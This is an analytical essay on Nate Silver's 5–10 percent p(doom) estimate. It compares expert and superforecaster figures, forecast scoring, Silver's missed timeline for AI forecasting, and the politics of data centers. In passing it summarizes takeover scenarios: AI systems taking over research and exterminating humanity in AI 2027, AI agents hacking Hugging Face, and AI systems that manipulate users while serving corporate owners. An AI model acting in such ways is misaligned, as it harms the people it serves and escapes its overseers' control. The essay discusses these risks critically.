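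The superforecasters have a serious argument that killing nearly everyone is hard. Hadshar lists objections from the teams' discussions: the logistics would be extremely difficult, people would fight back, and an AI system would gain little by hunting down the millions who live in very remote places. The worried side answered that an AI system might invent means we can't foresee, or might use up what we need to live without intending to kill anyone. It might also need to succeed only once. That is a good reply to someone who is sure of survival, but it doesn't establish whether the probability should be 1 percent or 10 percent.

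There is also a case for trusting the superforecasters over the AI experts. People go into AI research partly because they believe AI will change the world, and their colleagues reinforce that belief. Narayanan and Kapoor add that specialists have tended to do worse than trained forecasters where their predictions could be checked. In the XPT, the participants who best predicted other people's answers were also the least worried. The top fifth of AI experts by that measure had a median estimate of 0.24 percent for extinction by 2100. However, that group had only five people, and superforecasters did well on the measure mainly by predicting one another's answers, which may only show that they know each other.

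Someone who can't choose between the two groups could pool them. The simple average of 8.8 and 0.7 percent is 4.75 percent. The other common method is to average the odds geometrically, by multiplying them together and taking the square root:

√(0.088/0.912 × 0.007/0.993) ≈ 0.026, which is a probability of about 2.5 percent.

This arithmetic is only an illustration, and Silver hasn't endorsed either method. The simple average suits someone who thinks one group is right but has no idea which. The geometric method suits someone who thinks each group has part of the evidence. In the discussion under *Dissolving AI risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the author defends the geometric method as the sounder default but grants that there is a reasonable argument for the simple average. The geometric method's drawback is that a single answer of zero makes the whole result zero.

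Both results fall below Silver's range. A weighted average of the two groups reaches 5 percent only if the experts get slightly more than half the weight, and no weighting reaches 10 percent. Silver is therefore siding with the experts rather than taking a position midway between the groups, unless the dystopias in his definition account for the gap.

### Is p(doom) a forecast at all?

In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to estimate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city would die before they were six. The Cosmos Institute compares his figure with p(doom) because anyone with the same records could check it. A forecast needs some way to be judged better or worse than another, and there is barely any way to do this for p(doom).

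Forecasters usually grade themselves by the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the century ends without a catastrophe, a forecaster who said 5 percent will score 0.0025 and one who said 0.5 percent will score 0.000025, a difference of about 0.0025. For Trump's win in 2016, Silver's 29 percent scored about 0.50 and the prediction markets' 17 percent about 0.69. That difference is about 75 times as large, but even it is weak evidence about who was the better forecaster.

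If you trusted the two doom forecasters equally beforehand, a century of survival should leave you at about 51 to 49 in favor of the more optimistic one. A hundred planets like ours would settle the matter, since the first forecaster would expect about five of them to be lost and the second would expect none or one. We have only one planet, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it were lost.

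Narayanan and Kapoor show that a good record on other questions doesn't tell us much about whether a forecaster's estimates of rare risks are accurate either. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an estimate below 1 percent. That forecaster may be overstating rare dangers by a factor of 10,000. Yet it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show the difference with a logarithmic score, and a trillion with the Brier score, because the two forecasters' scores differ only on rare events, and only slightly. Underestimates can be penalized much more heavily. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so a forecaster who is unsure does best to round up.

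They also argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for AI existential risk. The forecaster can count similar events in the past, but there are none. The forecaster can reason from a reliable theory, as astronomers do with asteroids, but nobody has such a theory of AI. Or the forecaster can ask people to trust their judgment, but forecasters' answers range from nearly zero to nearly one. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. When the XPT's organizers asked members of the public about extinction in odds, with examples of rare events, instead of in percentages, the median answer fell about a millionfold. Ezra Karger, one of those organizers, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that nobody knows how to get good answers about very small probabilities.

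They conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on these numbers. A forecaster can give a number without reasons, but a government that restricts what people may build owes them an explanation, and "some forecasters said 5 percent" isn't one. Their argument seems right to me about legitimacy but wrong about much else.

Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a probability judgment about something that has never happened. A reader objected under their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions make it worse. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, defends probability estimates as a supplement to scenario planning, partly because they let people track who has been right about AI progress.

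The argument resumed in autumn 2026 over Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade, which is far higher than any group in the table gives for a comparable event. Harford suspected that people noticed the estimate because AI agents had recently hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. He quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, who called 10 percent "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

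Harford's main complaint is that a number can be accurate and still useless. He tells of a mainframe manufacturer whose planners forecast the world's demand for computing power but never asked what form it would take. Even with a perfect forecast, the company would have missed laptops and game consoles. Likewise, someone who knew that p(doom) was exactly 7 percent wouldn't know whether to worry about engineered viruses or runaway agents.

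Silver thinks more highly of a project that Tetlock has joined, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of disasters of many sizes, starting with a thousand deaths. We'll find out whether the smaller disasters happen, and that may tell us something about the larger ones. The forecasters put the chance that AI kills around a billion people by 2050 at under 5 percent. But the LEAP results suggest that this approach is limited, because experts and superforecasters already roughly agree about the smaller disasters. Seeing whether those happen won't do much to show which group is right about extinction.

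The usual reply to people who reject p(doom) altogether is that decisions imply a probability whether or not anyone states it. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 trillion and would certainly prevent a $100 trillion disaster. A government that turns it down as too expensive is acting as if the chance of disaster were below 1 percent. If the measure had only a one in five chance of working, the threshold would be 5 percent, and it would matter a good deal whether the experts or the superforecasters were right.

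This reply shows that nobody can avoid the question, but it doesn't make anyone's answer reliable. Often the answer doesn't need to be precise. When the XPT's organizers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, the experts and the superforecasters both gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters thought extinction from AI was very unlikely.

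Another reader, commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, raised a further problem with basing decisions on p(doom). A person may give a low figure because they expect governments and companies to take the danger seriously. Similarly, if astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, we would try to deflect it, and a forecast that assumed success would give a low chance of impact. It would be absurd to cancel the deflection mission because of that forecast. Silver doesn't say how much prevention his 5 to 10 percent assumes.

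Silver has given reasons to be wary of such numbers. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said people in the River tend to quantify even things that are hard to quantify. He recalled that television news during the pandemic ran a constant count of COVID cases and deaths, while no ticker showed the unhappiness of people cut off from their friends or what children lost by missing school. He objected to letting the count crowd out everything else, but he didn't conclude that anyone should have stopped counting.

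## Silver's forecasts of AI progress and what he thinks should be done

Silver has put dates on some of his predictions about AI, which makes them easier to check than his p(doom). The best test so far is a prediction about his own trade, forecasting. In 2024 he told the economist Tyler Cowen that AI would need at least 10 to 15 years to become as good as human superforecasters, while Cowen expected it to take two or three.

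Silver and Cowen returned to the question in July 2025, in *Nate Silver on Life’s Mixed Strategies (Ep. 251)*, an episode of Cowen's podcast Conversations with Tyler. Silver thought his forecast was still about right. He put AI's progress over the year at roughly the 40th percentile of what he would have expected, slightly slower than his middle guess. Cowen, whose own estimate was now one to two years, thought Silver was much too pessimistic about the timetable.

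Cowen was right. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. The contest is open to both people and machines, and no AI had won it before. A lucky entrant can win a cup, so the direct comparison in Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) is better evidence. On questions from May to August, a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the gap had been 20 points.

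The bots were well behind Metaculus's professionals when Silver stood by his forecast, but they caught up within about a year. That was about eight years before 2034, the earliest date he had forecast. Those professionals may not be exactly the people he and Cowen had in mind, and questions about one summer don't test skill at predicting the next decade, but these caveats do little to excuse such a large error.

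Silver misjudged AI's progress in forecasting, the field he knows best. He had long doubted that computers could replace expert judgment. While promoting his first book in 2012, he told Quartz that he would "be happy to lay a lot of money against" the idea of machines taking over. He meant that computers could crunch the data but an experienced person had to make the intricate decisions, and he wasn't talking about rogue AI. In 2025 he told Cowen that theory matters in poker, but that local and specific information always matters more. Someone who believes this will probably expect the last bit of forecasting skill to be the hardest to automate. That may be why Silver was slow to see AI's progress coming, though this is a guess that fits both remarks.

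His own experience with AI may have influenced him in the same direction. In *Why does everyone hate data centers?* (Silver, 2026), an August conversation with the journalist Jasmine Sun, he says he has spent about 700 hours since March building sports and election models with Claude and ChatGPT. He calls AI essential to his work and estimates that it makes building a model 30 percent faster. But Claude also put a crude simplification into his World Cup forecast. He caught it before release, and he says in a footnote that AI is nowhere near able to do such work on its own. Spending a summer fixing errors like that would make anyone more aware of what AI does badly. He had also begun to see OpenAI's model Sol run the right regressions from a short prompt.

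### From speed to p(doom)

Suppose Silver's forecast amounted to a 5 percent chance that AI would match the best human forecasters by the end of 2026, and Cowen's to a 60 percent chance. Someone who had trusted them equally about the speed of AI should now favor Cowen by 12 to 1 because of this single result. A century of survival would be far weaker evidence for choosing between two rival p(doom)s.

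It is less clear how much this should change Silver's p(doom). The table below starts from the odds on AI's impact that he gave ChinaTalk in 2025, which are the only figures in the table that are his. The chance of doom is assumed to be 20 percent if a transformation comes soon and 10 percent if it takes one to three decades, because people would have more time to learn how to control AI.

| | Soon | Later | Not transformative | Chance of doom |
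|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver's 2025 odds | 25% | 25% | 50% | 7.5% |
| All of "later" moves to "soon" | 50% | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| Most of the remaining doubt goes too | 80% | 0% | 20% | 16% |

Silver's p(doom) could stay between 5 and 10 percent even if he moved all the probability he puts on "later" to "soon". It would leave that range only if he also became much more confident that AI will transform the world, or that a transformation would end badly. The forecasting results are mostly evidence about timing. They are slight evidence about whether a transformation will come, since they removed one supposed limit on AI. They are hardly evidence about how it would end, because a system can predict elections very well without having any goal that endangers people.

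### Politics and the AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. In one of its two endings, they go on to exterminate humanity. Silver, who spoke to the authors, mainly objects that the scenario plays down politics. He told Sun that a transformation that fast can't coincide with politics as normal.

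Silver sees two possible conclusions from this and doesn't know which is right. One is that politics might become abnormal too, to the point of literal revolutions. The other is that the scenario describes a politically impossible world, in which case something must be wrong with the forecast. He does give the scenario credit for making its stand-in for OpenAI very unpopular.

The second conclusion also assumes that politics would slow AI down *in time*, and the faster AI improves, the less time voters have to act. Sun reports that people in the industry see opposition to data centers as an annoyance. Moratoriums generally stop only new construction, and a data center takes about four years to come online, so people who expect a takeoff within four years think the ones already under way will be enough. They were somewhat worried when Texas slowed construction, because they had assumed they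 could always build there. So Silver's objection is a reason to expect delays and bottlenecks, but a weak reason to call the whole scenario impossible.

In "The singularity won't be gentle", a Silver Bulletin post from early 2026, Silver rejected the forecast in Sam Altman's essay "The Gentle Singularity". Altman thinks people will adapt to superintelligence and find new things to want and do, as they did after the Industrial Revolution. Silver expects profound political effects that nobody can predict in detail, and he reminded Sun that the American and French Revolutions accompanied the Industrial Revolution.

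The history supports little more than the word "accompanied." Steam power had barely reached France by 1789, and debt and the price of bread had far more to do with the French Revolution. The English machine-breakers of the 1810s and the later growth of communism are better examples, and they were serious enough to support Silver's point. But almost any turmoil would count as confirming a prediction of unpredictable upheaval.

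He has been more specific about elections. A week before the midterms of 3 November 2026, he said on Ezra Klein's podcast that AI "could be the biggest issue of 2028", according to Newsweek's *Nate Silver’s midterm predictions on "end of the Trump era" and AI* (2026). He was less sure about AI's effect on the 2026 elections but thought it might matter "more than people assume". To test this, he suggested checking whether Republican candidates did worse than expected in places with big data center projects.

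Voters then sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, as Political Wire (2026) reports in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. This confirms that a backlash exists, but it doesn't show that AI changes how people vote for candidates, which is what Silver's test would measure. Sun had found that about 70 percent of people oppose data centers, but few rank them among their top issues unless somebody wants to build one nearby. The test would need care because developers look for cheap land near the power grid, and such places may have been shifting politically for other reasons.

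Silver is wary of the polling too. Pollsters can check an election poll against the result but have no such check for an issue poll, and respondents often give smart-sounding answers on subjects they have barely thought about. In August he read public feeling about AI as negative, fairly weak and still forming.

### Whether to stop

In *On the Edge*, Silver says he would not permanently and irrevocably stop AI. That separates him from Soares, but someone could reject a permanent stop and still want a long pause. A ten-year pause would lose only ten years of whatever good AI would have done. If AI could do as much good as its builders hope, giving it up forever might itself count as a loss of humanity's long-term potential.

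Letting AI development go ahead is still hard to reconcile with Silver's rule about the risk of ruin, because his own estimate of the risk is higher than the rule allows. Delay is the obvious solution, since it keeps the benefits available while people try to reduce the risk. Silver's premises support this argument, but it works only if people use the time well.

Silver's concern about AI also differs from Pascal's wager, which says that even a tiny chance of heaven justifies belief because the reward is infinite. He told Conversations with Tyler that he'd put the probability at 0.001, and that he prefers to work on tractable problems, though he's glad some people worry about the strange ones. His estimate for AI is 50 to 100 times higher. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100, 0.38 percent, is only about four times higher. If Silver had sided with them instead of the experts,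 he might have left AI risk to the people who worry about strange problems.

By August 2026 he sounded unimpressed by the upside as well. He told Sun that the labs were offering a "90-10 gamble", with a 10 percent chance of destroying everything and a 90 percent chance of a utopia where nobody has to work. He doesn't want that utopia and prefers things as they are now, when ChatGPT can find the problem if his model does something weird at two in the morning, so he gets to bed sooner.

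If the present is worth 1 and ruin is worth 0, a gamble with a 90 percent chance of utopia has a positive expected return whenever the utopia is worth more than about 1.11. Utopia sounds as if it would easily be more than 11 percent better than the present, which is much of the gamble's appeal to people in the River. Silver is saying that, for him, it wouldn't be. But he is successful and loves his work, and someone with an incurable disease might reasonably value the same future at many times the present.

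Sun objects to the gamble because nobody is asking most of the people whose lives it would risk. She has heard people in San Francisco accept a 20 percent chance that everyone dies in exchange for a 50 percent chance of living forever, a bet she doubts most people would take. Unlike a poker player who goes all in, anyone making this bet would be risking other people's lives as well as their own.

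### Bad futures with everyone alive

In his January 2025 post, Silver wanted the left, the right and the center all to engage with AI, partly because he feared it could concentrate power even if nobody died. He calls one such future "Hyper-Commodified Casino Capitalism". A reader summarized the book's description of it in *Late Stage Capitalism*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board. In this summary, economic growth may be high, but most people don't have meaningful jobs. A few large companies and their AI systems have more power than elected governments. Many people let AI systems make their decisions, and these systems supposedly serve them but keep them clicking buttons. Humanity's soul dies "a slow and unmourned death" in the mid-2050s.

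It's unclear whether this scenario belongs in Silver's p(doom), which includes dystopias caused by misaligned AI. The AI systems work against their users, but they may be doing exactly what their owners want. If Silver excludes it, the total chance of a future he would hate is higher than 5 to 10 percent, perhaps much higher. One person in the thread thought the scenario described the final stages of the present rather than the future.

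In August 2026, Silver said the post had told the left to stop calling the tools useless. He said it had also argued that AI gave the left an opportunity to make all its points about oligarchy and corporations, because hardly anyone in Silicon Valley would claim that AI will make people more equal.

The left has since taken up much of that argument, though mostly for local reasons. Sun spent ten days in Wisconsin and Michigan and heard very little about the technology unless she asked. Residents were angry at local officials who had signed nondisclosure agreements with developers and, as they saw it, sold them out. She says the fear in Silicon Valley is "big model scary", while in the Midwest it's "big corporation scary". But she was surprised to find that Abdul El-Sayed, a progressive running for the Senate in Michigan, was quite worried about existential risk.

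When AI companies describe this as a public relations problem, Silver replies that they have "an actual issue". It makes sense for residents to wonder whether a secret deal is good for their town.

But the backlash could make his second fear worse. Sun expects that if computing power runs short, AI companies will go on developing AI, keep their best models for themselves and charge everyone else more. In that case, moratoriums on data centers would do little to reduce the risk of extinction and would widen the gap between the companies and the public. Silver hasn't offered a policy that addresses both dangers. The best pitch he has heard from the industry, to make AI part of a national revival of manufacturing, power generation and robotics, might make AI more popular but wouldn't make it safer.

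### "Moving way too fast"

Introducing his post of 24 November 2026, Silver describes an "insane" race toward "recursive superintelligence" and writes that the labs have no plan to control it or to "align it with broader human interests". The term presumably means superintelligence reached through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Control and alignment in this sense are separate problems, because a company could keep perfect control of a superintelligence and still use it against broader human interests.

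As worded, this is a judgment about how people are managing the risk. Racing toward superintelligence without a plan would be reckless whether p(doom) were 5 percent or 50 percent. "Too fast" is a similar judgment. In 2025 Silver compared AI's progress with what he had expected, but here he compares it with people's ability to keep AI under control, so he could call it too fast without having changed his forecast.

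Bad management could still be a reason to raise the estimate, depending on what Silver had assumed. If he gave 5 to 10 percent expecting the labs to have a convincing plan by the time they got close to superintelligence, he should raise it on finding that they don't. If he had always expected them to race ahead without one, the estimate already accounts for that.
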